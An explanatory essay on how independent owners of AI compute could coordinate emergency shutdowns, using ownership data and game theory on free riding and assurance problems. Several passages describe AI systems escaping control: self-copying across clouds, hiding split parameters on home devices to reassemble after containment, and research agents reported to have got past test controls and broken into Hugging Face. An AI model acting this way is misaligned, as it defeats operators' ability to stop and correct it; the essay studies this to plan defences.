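# Coordinating an Emergency Response Among Independent Owners of AI Compute

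## Who controls AI compute and what an emergency would ask of them

AI compute is the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems, together with the data centres that house them. Cloud companies, AI developers, governments, universities and private individuals each control some of it, and each can stop only its own machines. This becomes a problem in an emergency where a harmful AI system runs, or could soon run, on several owners' machines. For example, a system might copy itself from one company's servers to another's, or an automated cyberattack might move from victim to victim within hours. Stopping the system or attack may take joint emergency action, which is a step that works only if several owners take it within a short time. The step could be as small as closing an account or as large as switching off data centres.

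Most of the work directly relevant to planning for such events dates from the past year, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026). Much of it concerns loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. The term "operators" is imprecise, because several separate parties are usually involved between the power supply and the model.

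### Who can see and stop what

At Abilene, Texas, Oracle runs a large data-centre site for OpenAI. Oracle leases its buildings and spends most of its capital on computing equipment, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips. OpenAI rents the machines, runs its models on them and sells access to businesses, which build products for customers of their own. The roles in a chain like this differ in what they can see and what they can switch off:

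- The data-centre operator runs the power, the cooling and the doors. It sees how much electricity each hall draws and can cut the supply. It has little means of telling what the chips are computing.
- The chip owner holds title to the hardware. This is often the cloud provider itself, but it can be an investor with no access to the machines at all.
- The cloud provider rents the chips out. It sees which account uses which machines, how busy they are and where their traffic goes. Contracts and encryption usually keep it from looking inside a customer's work. It can suspend an account or disconnect its machines.
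- The tenant, a customer who runs AI on chips that someone else owns, sees its own programs and logs and can stop its own jobs. It sees nothing of its neighbours.
- The model developer trained the model. Where it also runs the service, it sees requests and answers, and it can block a user or withdraw the model.

The party that can shut down the most compute tends to know the least about what is running on it, while the party best placed to recognise strange behaviour by a model can shut down the least. Legal title matters less than either control or knowledge. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, a data centre near Memphis, but xAI, the AI developer that is now part of SpaceX, operates it. For emergency purposes, the compute owner is whoever can physically or administratively stop a given set of chips.

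A developer also may not control all the machines that run its models. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own machines, and OpenAI gets a share of the revenue but has no operational control. These machines may equal about a quarter of the compute that OpenAI rents. If OpenAI withdrew a model from its own service, Microsoft would still have to withdraw it from Microsoft's.

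### How the chips are divided

AI compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents, which convert every chip into a number of Nvidia's H100 processors according to its rated speed. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Google held about 5 million, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together held just over 5%. The five largest American hyperscalers (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, up from the 63% that Epoch AI gives for the start of 2024. Governments own little by comparison. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems built since 2019, shows companies' share of computing performance rising quickly as the share held by governments and universities shrank.

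The best-known AI developers rent most of their compute. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that the two own very little of that hardware. Some developers rent from competitors. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, a direct competitor, and Google, the largest owner of AI compute, also rents from SpaceX. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's total in late 2025. An emergency agreement among developers alone would therefore probably leave out most of the world's AI compute.

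An agreement among the five hyperscalers would do better, but it would leave out many smaller owners. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer clouds that specialise in AI, had about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and xAI had about 550,000. Epoch AI also counts at least dozens of smaller AI clouds, along with national projects owned mostly by private companies, businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific laboratories. This remainder holds roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power, and Epoch knows of no full breakdown of it. Its share may also be growing, since Nvidia told investors that customers outside the top five led the company's growth in the quarter ending January 2026.

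Some owners are unknown. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The number is very uncertain, and Epoch's own range for those years is 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Tenants can also be hard to identify. Machines that Chinese companies rent remotely make up about a fifth of China's AI compute, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. An American export rule issued in November 2026 treats a foreign data centre as a possible violator if its operator will not answer questions about its customers.

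How much the smaller owners matter depends on the emergency. Training a leading model takes an enormous cluster, which few owners have, but running a copy takes far fewer chips. If one copy of a large model needs sixteen H100-class chips, a plausible figure for the bigger models that anyone can download, then 1% of the 2025 world total could run about 12,500 copies. Five companies with 71% of the chips could together halt a great deal of AI activity and still leave a self-copying system many places to run.

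Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. These shares measure where the chips are located, so they differ from the ownership shares above. An emergency response would also involve ordinary cloud servers, because an attacker can use them to route traffic or store files. The cloud market is a little less concentrated than ownership of AI compute. Amazon has 26% of it, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to ABC Color's *El gasto mundial en servicios en la nube crece un 55 %* (2026).

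### The possible steps, from watching to powering down

An owner faced with a dangerous system can respond in several ways. The times in this table are rough order-of-magnitude estimates based on how each step works, not measurements. Each time is counted from when someone with authority decides to act.

| Step | Who can take it | Time | Harm to uninvolved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching more closely | Developer, tenant, cloud provider | Minutes to hours | Little, beyond some loss of privacy |
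| Revoking credentials (the keys that let a program into other systems) | Whoever issued them | Seconds to minutes; some temporary keys work until they expire | Other programs that share the key stop working |
| Isolating machines from the network | Tenant, cloud provider | Minutes | Services on those machines go down |
| Throttling (fewer requests or chips per hour) | Developer, cloud provider | Minutes | Slower service for everyone under the limit |
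| Stopping one model | Each party that serves it | Minutes to hours for each service | Every product built on the model fails |
| Cutting networks | Cloud provider, network operators | Minutes inside one company, hours or more across several | Every tenant in the affected region |
| Powering down | Data-centre operator, electricity supplier | Seconds for a hard cut, longer for an orderly one; restarting can take days | Everyone in the building, or everyone on the grid |

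Switching compute off is mostly fast, but deciding to do it takes longer. According to Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. This sensibly makes stopping the default. But the rule applies only to OpenAI's staff, and the 30 minutes start only after monitoring detects something.

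*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes four milder steps that developers can try before withdrawing a model: block particular users, limit how often anyone can call the model, remove features, or forbid certain uses. It also proposes that developers list safety-critical customers in advance, such as emergency services and energy companies, so that a restriction can spare them. This preparation makes a restriction less disruptive, so a manager might be more willing to approve one at short notice.

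At the far end of the table, the costs are large even for the owner. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt AI data centre brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Its owner would therefore lose a little over $250,000 for each hour offline, not counting the tenants' losses. An owner might prefer to leave this expense to others, which economists call free riding.

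Some practitioners consider the drastic steps a distraction. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the data company ThoughtSpot, argues that companies should instead know which access keys each agent holds and cancel only those. Its reasoning is that large organisations run thousands of models and services on shared infrastructure, so shutting everything down to stop one agent does more damage than the agent. This seems right for incidents inside one company, but cancelling keys would not stop a system that has copied itself elsewhere and no longer depends on keys the company controls.

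Stopping a program also does not undo what it has already done. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to a bank; halting the agent may not stop the payment. It also reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to cut the links between agents and the machines running their models, as well as stopping the agents' own processes.

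Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt:

- Class 0 covers anything up to the disruption of a single data centre: closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, automatic kill switches.
- Class 1 covers shutting down particular clusters or whole cloud regions, cutting networks selectively or broadly, and disabling autonomous robots.
- Class 2 covers the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure on a wide scale, above all electric power. Medical care, food and water would fail for what could be billions of people, so he reserves it for a threat to human control itself.

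Within each class, the response depends on whether anything is resisting it. In an accident, such as trading agents caught in a runaway loop, he favours circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs set up in advance and quick to reset, like the halts that stock exchanges impose when prices collapse. Against a system that resists, he favours a series of deliberate, escalating steps, each of which stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. The circuit breakers would meet little political opposition and could be put in place now, but the escalating steps need authorisation at the level of national security.

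The scheme is a good guide to proportion, but its classes track only the damage a measure does, not how many owners must act. One provider alone can shut down a whole cloud region, which is a Class 1 measure. Cancelling the same stolen key at forty small clouds harms almost nobody, yet it fails if even one of them does nothing. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident too big for one data centre will rarely be confined to two or three, since it would probably involve many agents or scattered copies. If so, owners will get little practice on medium-sized incidents before they face a large one.

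### When one owner is not enough

An emergency needs joint action when the harmful activity can continue elsewhere even after a single owner has done everything in its power to stop it.

Within a single chain of control, usually only one party has to act. If a tenant cannot stop its own runaway program, the cloud provider can suspend the account, and if the provider cannot, the building's operator can cut the power. Across separate chains, every owner has to act because each can shut down only its own machines. They also have to act before the system can move. If it needs six hours to set itself up on new machines, the owners have six hours to stop it, regardless of how serious the harm is.

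A single owner can handle many alarming events alone. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which political operatives use a company's model to destabilise a small country, while other agents running on the same model steal chip designs. The company restores an hourly limit on requests for everyone except listed critical customers, and keeps it for months while it finds the culprits. This works because no one else runs the model.

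The clearest case for joint action is an AI system that has copied itself onto many owners' machines. Gruetzemacher describes an early window in which a capable system has escaped but has not yet secured spare machines, when one or two owners might still be able to stop it. After that, owners would have to find copies spread across clouds and household devices. He also sketches how such a system could survive a successful containment. It could split its parameters into pieces, hide them on thousands of home devices, and leave behind a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the model once restrictions ease, though the model would then run slowly. Owners therefore have to coordinate the restart as carefully as the shutdown, because one owner who reconnects uncleaned machines too early can undo the work of all the others.

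An attack through a third party's servers is less clear-cut. In July 2026, OpenAI's research agents got past the controls on a security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a case like that, the company running the agents can end the attack at its source if it knows the agents are its own. The victim sees hostile traffic from an intermediate server and can protect only itself. That server's owner may notice nothing. Until somebody combines what all three can see, each can block its own part of the attack while the agents switch to another route. Any stolen passwords can still be used after the agents have stopped.

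Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the hardest case. O'Brien and colleagues excluded them in 2023, reasoning that a developer's restrictions on them are largely unenforceable. Their capabilities have changed considerably since then. Bogaart and colleagues report an offline test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each and without human input. The same approach failed against Chrome, though the testers think better prompting or a stronger model could change that.

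If the developer of GLM 5.3 closed its own service, every downloaded copy of the model would keep working. Cloud providers could refuse to host tenants who misuse the model, if they could identify them, but a provider that did this alone would mostly send those tenants to its competitors. If the providers acted together, they could keep misuse off the large clusters, where an attacker could run thousands of copies at once, but they could not stop people from running copies on private machines.

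## Why owners leave the cost of acting to one another

A cloud provider that cuts off a dangerous tenant loses the tenant's business, but everyone the tenant might have harmed becomes safer, including competing providers that did nothing. Economists call such a benefit a public good because people enjoy it whether or not they helped provide it. National defence is the standard example, and containing a runaway AI system would be another. If enough owners shut down their machines to stop the system, owners who kept theirs running would be just as safe.

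Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that groups often fail to provide collective goods even when every member wants them. Economists had often assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. Olson's dictionary article *collective action* (2008) gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports. A farmer who pays dues to the organisation lobbying for the tariff gets the same price for his crop as one who doesn't, and his dues alone will almost certainly not determine whether the tariff passes. So he and his neighbours keep their money. Olson allowed for exceptions where the group is small, or where members are rewarded for contributing or punished for not contributing. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that his argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

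The philosopher Garrett Cullity, in *The Free Rider Problem*, gives three conditions under which members of a group may have reason to free ride: each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member loses more than it gains by contributing, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others choose. A small cloud company with 1% of the affected chips would probably meet all three if someone asked it to shut down. The largest owners are few and watch one another closely, so their choices do affect each other.

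Owners can start free riding well before an emergency. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha describes readiness for an AI crisis as a public good too, because its benefits spread widely while its costs fall on whoever slows development or pays for standby capacity.

### Three ways in which efforts combine

How much damage free riding does depends on how the owners' efforts add up to a result. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules, each of which fits some kind of AI emergency:

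- Under the best-shot rule, only the largest single effort counts, so one owner can do the job for everyone. An example is working out how to recognise a spreading program and publishing the answer.
- Under the summation rule, every effort adds a little. If an automated attack runs from many clouds at once, each provider that cuts it off reduces the number of machines attacking.
- Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest effort decides the result, so all must act. A self-copying system that survives on one owner's machines can spread again from there.

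Hirshleifer found that groups fall furthest short of what would be best for them under the best-shot rule, and much less short under the weakest-link rule. When all must act, an owner that stays out ruins the result for itself too, so it gains nothing by leaving the work to others. It may still hold back because it doubts that the others will act.

Real cases often fall between these rules. Cornes (2007) treats Hirshleifer's weakest-link and best-shot games as extremes, with "weaker link" and "better shot" situations between them. Shutting down most of a self-copying system's hosts might slow it enough for defenders to catch up, even if a few copies survive. Each shutdown would then help somewhat, and free riding would become a problem again.

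### When every action adds a little

Where efforts add up, an owner that considers only its own interest acts if

s × L > c

Here s is the amount by which an owner's action reduces the chance of disaster, L is that owner's own loss if a disaster happens, and c is its cost of acting.

Suppose an attack is running on the machines of 20 owners. A disaster would cost each owner ten times as much as shutting off its own part of the attack (L = 10c), and each shutdown lowers the chance of disaster by two percentage points (s = 2%). A shutdown is then worth 0.02 × 10c = 0.2c to the owner that does it, a fifth of its cost, but 20 × 0.2c = 4c to the 20 owners together, four times its cost. If all of them acted, the chance of disaster would fall by 40 points, and each owner would gain 4c at a cost of c.

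But no owner acts, because each would be 0.8c better off staying online even if it knew for certain that the other 19 would shut down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies' reluctance to slow down. Each owner would have reason to act if it were paid slightly more than 0.8c for shutting down, or penalized by the same amount for staying online. Better information about the others' intentions would not help.

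An owner who doubts the alarm has less reason to shut down. If shutting down would cut the chance of disaster by 8 percentage points in a real emergency, but the owner thinks the alarm has only a one-in-four chance of being real, the expected reduction, s, is back to 2%.

The 4c also leaves out everyone who owns no compute. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to people who are not their customers, since that harm costs the company less than it costs society. A disaster that closed hospitals would enter an owner's L only through lawsuits, regulation and lost business. Those losses could still be large, even for an owner with no part in the incident. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic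 told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and new rules that hurt Anthropic's business.

Owners choose how much to do as well as whether to do anything. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian models a computer system whose reliability depends on the total effort of several parties. The party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, but only as much as is best for itself, and the others do nothing. If the parties are identical, adding more of them leaves the total effort unchanged, although the amount that would be best for the group keeps growing.

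The order in which parties act also matters. If the party that cares most about reliability can commit first, it may choose to do nothing and leave the job to a party that cares less and will therefore do less. Varian concludes that, for the most security, the party with the lower ratio of benefit to cost should go first. In an emergency, this suggests asking the most reluctant owners to declare their positions early, so that the owner with the most at stake cannot hope that they will do the work. However, the model leaves out the time lost while owners wait for one another, which could matter more than the order in a fast attack.

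### When one owner would be enough

If ten cloud companies each carry some of an attack's traffic, any of them could analyse the attacking program and publish a way to block it. The work would take staff time and might reveal a breach of the company's own systems, and one good analysis would be as useful as ten. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed such situations in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Each owner would rather act than suffer the disaster, but would most prefer that another owner act.

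If the owners know which of them will act, the problem is solved, because that owner does the work and the rest can rely on it. The trouble comes when they are alike, must decide at the same moment and have no agreed volunteer. In the outcome where they all behave alike, each acts only some of the time. Call the chance that any given owner stays out q. An owner that acts pays c for certain. An owner that stays out loses L only if the other N − 1 owners all stay out too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). Each owner is indifferent between acting and waiting when

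c = L × q^(N−1)

so q = (c/L)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N owners stay out is q^N, which equals (c/L)^(N/(N−1)). If acting costs a tenth of what each owner would lose in a disaster, so that c/L = 0.1, the results are:

| Owners able to act | Chance that a given owner acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 20 | 11% | 8.9% |

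An owner that knew it was the only one able to help would always help. As more owners become able to help, the chance that nobody does rises towards 10%. With two owners, both help 81% of the time, which wastes one owner's effort.

These percentages are not forecasts, because actual owners can telephone each other and some will lose much less by acting than others. But the same temptation to wait can arise over a single set of computers, where the tenant, the cloud provider and the building's operator may each be able to stop a runaway program. Each has a reason to hope that another will do it and answer to the customers afterwards.

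### What an owner pays to stop

Lost revenue is the easiest part of c to measure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre loses a little over $250,000 for each hour offline. A large developer would lose far more. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus. That comes to about $183 million a day, or $7.6 million an hour.

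A stop would cut Anthropic's income but leave most of its bills, because it charges customers largely by how much they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company owes around $450 billion under cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of them. It owes Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion "regardless of actual usage". Under terms like these, the cloud provider still gets paid if the tenant stops its own jobs, but the provider may lose money if it cuts the tenant off. So even when the two agree that a program has to stop, each may prefer that the other stop it.

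Stopping can also break contracts. Cloud providers commonly promise tenants a minimum percentage of uptime and owe them credits if they fall short. A promise of 99.99% allows about four minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, which an emergency shutdown would exceed almost at once. The tenants have made promises to their own customers, who will complain to the tenants first.

Lost training time is harder to price. Training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Developers save copies of a model during training, so a sudden stop should not destroy the whole run, but the chips sit idle and the finished model arrives later.

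Releasing a model later matters mainly because competitors may release theirs first. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce its revenue growth. In a July 2026 letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. During an emergency, customers could leave within the hour, because many businesses can already send their requests to more than one company's models. If every provider stopped at once, those customers would have nowhere to go. So c is highest for an owner that stops alone, and it falls as others join.

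The cost of acting matters mostly for drastic steps. Suppose a disaster would cost an owner $1 billion, and the owner could cut the chance of it by 2 percentage points by acting. Acting would then be worth $20 million to that owner. That is enough to cover the loss from closing any ordinary account, or from shutting down a 100-megawatt data centre for about three days. It would cover less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue.

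### One company slowing down alone

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted time to strengthen its security and the model's alignment, or how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions. Amodei called six weeks a substantial concession, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He did not make the delay depend on rivals doing the same.

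The public benefit seems to be small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group's model puts the resulting delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. On this estimate, everyone gets a few extra days to prepare, while Anthropic alone falls six weeks behind its own schedule. That resembles an owner with a small s. But rivals that carried on are not the only reason for the difference, because Anthropic's other research continued too, and Lifland's estimate does not separate the two effects.

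It is also unclear how much the delay cost Anthropic, whose shares rose 15.9% that day. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, notes that a major share index was adding the company at the day's close, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of the delay's effect. The post adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, that its new products came out on time, and that nobody outside the company can check the dates. If the post is right that the delay cost little, the delay fits the s × L test well, since a company should be most willing to take steps that cost it little.

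An earlier decision appears to have involved a larger sacrifice. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If his own account is accurate, the company accepted a serious competitive loss without waiting for its rivals.

Both decisions were planned restraint, not responses to an emergency. Anthropic chose the dates, no running service had to stop, and no other owner had to act. In an emergency shutdown, customers would lose working products within minutes, at a time nobody had chosen. Anthropic's record is therefore some evidence of how much competitive loss a company will accept, but very little evidence of whether it would switch off its services at an hour's notice.

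Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, thinks such individual decisions are not enough. After an earlier temporary slowdown at Anthropic, he told Fortune (2026) that companies need predictable and verifiable pacing across the whole frontier. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic had taken a similar view in June, saying a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could show that they had slowed.

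### Why some owners may act anyway

Unlike the 20 identical owners in the example, real owners differ enormously in size. An owner as large as Google may have so much at stake that it would benefit from acting even if nobody else did. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small", because once the largest member of a group has provided as much of the good as it wants, the smaller members benefit without contributing.

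A larger owner does not necessarily have more reason to act. An owner with ten times as many affected machines may remove ten times as much of the danger (s) by shutting them down, but it may also pay ten times as much (c) to do so. In that case, only a larger loss from a disaster (L) would give it more reason to act. For the biggest companies, L could be very large. If a disaster would reduce a company's value by $100 billion, cutting the chance of one by 2 percentage points would be worth $2 billion, or about eleven days of Anthropic's revenue. Nobody knows the right figure for L, and much of the disagreement over whether large companies would act is about how large it is.

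A company also has strong reasons to act when its own systems cause the danger. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI could remove much of the danger by itself, and it stood to take most of the blame. A cloud company whose servers only passed on the traffic would have had much less reason to act.

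Reputation can also make it profitable to act. Askell and colleagues argue that a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has good reason to take safety seriously. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he has seen this in hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Companies have also recently followed each other's public commitments. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI then did the same. Mowshowitz adds that neither company has given evaluators quite as much access as it promised.

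This pressure works best on behaviour that outsiders can see and that happens often. A customer cannot easily tell whether a cloud provider isolated a suspicious tenant in ten minutes or ten hours. Severe emergencies should also be rare, so owners have few chances to reward each other for helping or punish each other for staying out. Askell and colleagues add that companies cooperate more readily when a general failure would badly hurt them all, and when none of them risks much by cooperating while others do not. A general failure in an emergency would badly hurt every owner, but an owner that shuts down alone often risks a lot, because rivals that stay online can take its customers.

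People also free ride less than the theory implies. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three of Hirshleifer's rules in laboratory games. When players moved in turn and could see earlier moves, free riding was least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule, as the theory predicts. Even when players chose at the same time, they made some progress towards the best result for the group. This is encouraging, although laboratory players don't have to justify a loss to shareholders, as a manager who shuts down a data centre does.

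A few companies own much of the AI compute, which may be the best reason to hope that they could coordinate. Olson thought that a small group would normally provide a public good voluntarily, as long as "there is time for the needed bargaining". The five largest American owners are few enough to bargain. But Olson also warned that groups usually take quite some time to organise, and in an emergency the owners would have only hours. They would therefore have to agree beforehand on who does what and who pays for it.

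## Why owners who are willing may still fail to act together

Suppose 20 owners have agreed on who does what and who pays, but a single owner that stays online can ruin the response for all of them (a weakest-link emergency). An owner that doubts the others will shut down has a reason to stay online too, because if it shut down and another didn't, it would lose revenue and could still suffer the disaster.

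Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any hunter can leave and catch a hare by himself. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, so a hunter should stay if he trusts the others to stay, and go after the hare if he doesn't. Whichever outcome the hunters all expect is the one they bring about. This is also called an assurance problem, because each hunter lacks only assurance that the others will stay.

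### How sure an owner has to be

One owner's shutdown now prevents the disaster only if all the others shut down too, so s in the test s × L > c is the probability that they all do. If an owner would lose ten times as much from a disaster as from a shutdown (L = 10c), it should shut down when it thinks that probability is above 10%.

To reach even the 10% threshold, the owner must be confident in each of the 19 other companies. If it thinks each will act with probability r, independently of the others, then the probability that all 19 act is r^19, which is above 10% only if r is above 88.6%. With 50 owners, r has to be above 95.4%.

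| Owners | Confidence needed in each other owner | Chance that all act if each is 95% reliable | Reliability each needs for a 90% chance that all act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 56.2% | 77% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 77.4% | 60% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 88.6% | 36% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 95.4% | 8% | 99.8% |

Owners can also fail by accident. A night shift may miss the call, or the only manager with authority may be on a plane. If each of 20 owners independently carries out its shutdown 95% of the time, all 20 succeed only 36% of the time. Each owner would still be right to try, because the other 19 all succeed 38% of the time, and in those cases its own shutdown completes the response.

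A plan that can tolerate a few failures works much more often. If 18 of the 20 owners are enough, owners who are each 95% reliable succeed 92% of the time. But this tolerance can bring back free riding, because an owner's shutdown then matters only if exactly 17 of the other 19 shut down. That happens 18% of the time when each is 95% reliable, but only 1.4% of the time when each is 99% reliable. In the 99% case, an owner with L = 10c would do better to stay online and rely on the others.

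These figures assume that owners succeed or fail independently. Owners who respond to the same alarm would tend to act together or not at all. If all 20 follow a single signal that works 95% of the time, and nothing else goes wrong, they all act 95% of the time.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

In a real emergency, the owners might not know whether they need to stop 60% of the copies or 95%. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how this kind of doubt affects cooperation. They designed their game with climate change in mind but did not tell the players.

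In one experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg were put into groups of ten. Each student had €11, enough to buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and kept whatever they did not spend. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. Each student also had a separate €20 allowance, and lost about €15 of it if the group contributed too few chips. Before contributing, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution. The proposals and pledges were visible to everyone but not binding.

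Half of the groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips to avoid the loss, and 18 of those 20 groups succeeded. The other 20 groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, and none of them avoided the loss. They contributed just under 80 chips on average, although they had proposed about 167. Among players who knew the threshold, 98% gave at least as much as they had pledged, while nearly four in five of those who didn't know it gave less.

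This is mostly because an unknown threshold changes the incentives, turning the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone gives 15 chips, a player who holds back five expensive chips saves €5 but loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra expensive chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it. With the €0.05 bonus, that player gets back €0.20 for €1, while the group as a whole gets back €2.

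*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then tested three narrower ranges. Its theory predicted that groups could cooperate as long as the range was no wider than 15.8 chips, the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 net cost of an expensive chip.

| Where the threshold might lie | Groups certain to avoid the loss, out of 10 | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
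|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 (the other six had at least a 30% chance) | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 produced no successes, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 produced several. For owners with L = 10c, the same formula allows a range of about ten shutdowns. Twenty owners who know that between 15 and 20 of them must act could cooperate, while 200 owners who know only that the number is between 100 and 200 probably could not. Better technical information about how a system spreads could therefore make owners more willing to act, but only if it narrows the range enough.

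The 2012 experiment also tested uncertainty about the size of the loss. Some groups knew that it would be €15, and others knew only that it would be between €10 and €20, but this uncertainty made no significant difference. Mengesha, who applies these experiments to AI companies, writes that cooperation collapses when either the threshold or the consequences are uncertain, but the results support only the claim about the threshold. Owners may therefore not need to agree on exactly how bad a disaster would be. However, groups that fell short of the threshold always lost something, so the experiment did not test doubts about whether the danger was real.

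The success rates themselves are weak evidence of how companies would behave. Companies might cooperate more than the students did, because a company could be risking its survival instead of €15, would know whom it was dealing with, and could sign contracts that made its pledges binding. But they might also cooperate less, because the students had equal resources, had no rivals waiting to take their customers, and needed to give up only a few euros. The difference between known and unknown thresholds is more likely to apply to companies, because it follows from incentives they would face too.

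Each student also saw everyone's pledges on a screen and knew that the others saw them too, an advantage that owners in an emergency might lack.

### Knowing that the others know

A fact is common knowledge if everyone in a group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains why this matters with the coordinated attack problem. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet, and they can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture.

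General A sends the message "attack at dawn". He will not attack unless he knows it arrived, so General B sends back an acknowledgement. B knows A is waiting for the acknowledgement, so B will not attack unless he knows it arrived. A then has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. Each delivery adds one layer of knowledge about what the other general knows, but another layer is always missing.

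No exchange of messages can solve the problem. Suppose some number of messages were enough, and take the smallest such number. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if the message doesn't arrive. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that this was the smallest number. Two cloud companies that insist on certainty before shutting down would be unable to act for the same reason.

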